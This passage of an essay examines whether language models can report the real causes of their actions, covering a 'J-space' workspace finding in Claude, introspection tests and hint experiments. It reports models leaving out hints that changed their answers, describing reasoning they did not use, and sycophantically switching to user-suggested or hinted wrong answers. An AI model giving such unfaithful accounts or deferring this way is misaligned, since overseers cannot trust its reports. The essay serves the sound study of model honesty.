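Models may be able to report some of their processing but not the rest. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, claim to have found a part of Claude's processing that it can report. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) compares this part with the brain activity that people have conscious access to. People can describe, control and reason about a plan to go shopping, but not the processes that keep them upright while they read.

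Gurnee and colleagues call this part the J-space. For example, once the idea of France is active in it, Claude can use that idea to name the country's capital, currency or continent. When the researchers stopped Claude from using its J-space, it could still hold a normal conversation but lost its more advanced abilities. The J-space plays little part in speaking fluently, using correct grammar or recalling simple facts.

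This suggests a way to reconcile some of the results. Song and colleagues looked for self-knowledge in grammar and word prediction, the sort of processing that goes on without the J-space. Plunkett and colleagues asked about decisions between complicated options. Such decisions may depend on the J-space. If so, models might be able to report some of their reasons for a decision but not to introspect about their grammar. This is speculative, because the three groups studied different models, and Plunkett and colleagues did not examine the internals of theirs.

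The workspace was inspired by a theory of human consciousness that the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache helped to develop. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), they describe the finding as a reportable set of representations in the model's intermediate layers. Anthropic invited their commentary, and some of its findings changed in response to their questions, but the commentary is not an independent replication. *J-Space*, a blog post that reproduces a small example on a publicly available model, adds that the result does not show whether Claude has subjective experiences. Whether or not a model has such experiences, it could pass or fail a test of knowing its own reasons.

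A model may be able to report an idea that did not cause its action, just as the employer who was swayed by an accent could still talk fluently about the applicant's experience. A test of faithfulness would therefore have to cover influences outside the J-space as well as the ideas the model reports.

### Reporting a reason and judging it

These experiments suggest that language models sometimes know what produced their actions, but this ability is partial at most, and greater for some causes than for others. GPT-4o's reports about flats were far more accurate than guesses, and Opus 4.1 identified some planted thoughts with no false alarms. But models can also leave out a hint that changed their answer or describe a method of addition they didn't use, so their reports are hard to take on trust.

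Benson's condition concerns a different ability, judging whether a consideration is a good reason. The experiments with hints come close to testing this ability but don't, because a model gets full marks for admitting that it relied on a hint, whether or not it can tell good reasons from bad ones. The hints differ in this respect. A Stanford professor's opinion is a good reason to reconsider a chemistry question. A stolen answer key is even better evidence of the right answer, but there are good reasons not to use it. The claim that the model chose the same answer in an earlier conversation is weak evidence at best.

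Young's figures show that models often switch to a hinted wrong answer. DeepSeek-R1 answered 86.9 per cent of the questions correctly without a hint, but it switched to the hinted wrong answer in 41.2 per cent of runs, averaged over the six kinds of hint. Since it got only about 13 per cent of the questions wrong without a hint, it probably gave up a correct answer in at least a quarter of its runs. Deferring to a professor can be sensible even when the professor turns out to be wrong, so switching does not necessarily show poor judgment. To assess the model's judgment, we would need to know whether it defers less often to a professor of the wrong subject, or to one who has just made an obvious mistake.

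The same problem affects evidence that models can correct a reason after someone criticises it. Young cites work by Sharma and colleagues, who found that five leading AI assistants consistently shifted towards answers that users suggested. If a model with this tendency drops a bad reason when a user objects, that is little evidence of competence unless the model also resists bad objections.

Plunkett and colleagues' experiment separates the two abilities most clearly, because they chose the weights at random. Their Macbeth might want low ceilings for no reason, and a model that reported this preference exactly would get a perfect score. The researchers could extend the experiment by telling the model that Macbeth keeps hitting his head. If the model then gave less weight to low ceilings, in its choices as well as its reports, it would have treated that as a reason. If it kept choosing low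 ceilings and accurately reporting that it wanted them, it would be like Benson's student when she says frankly that she is worth less without the right look.
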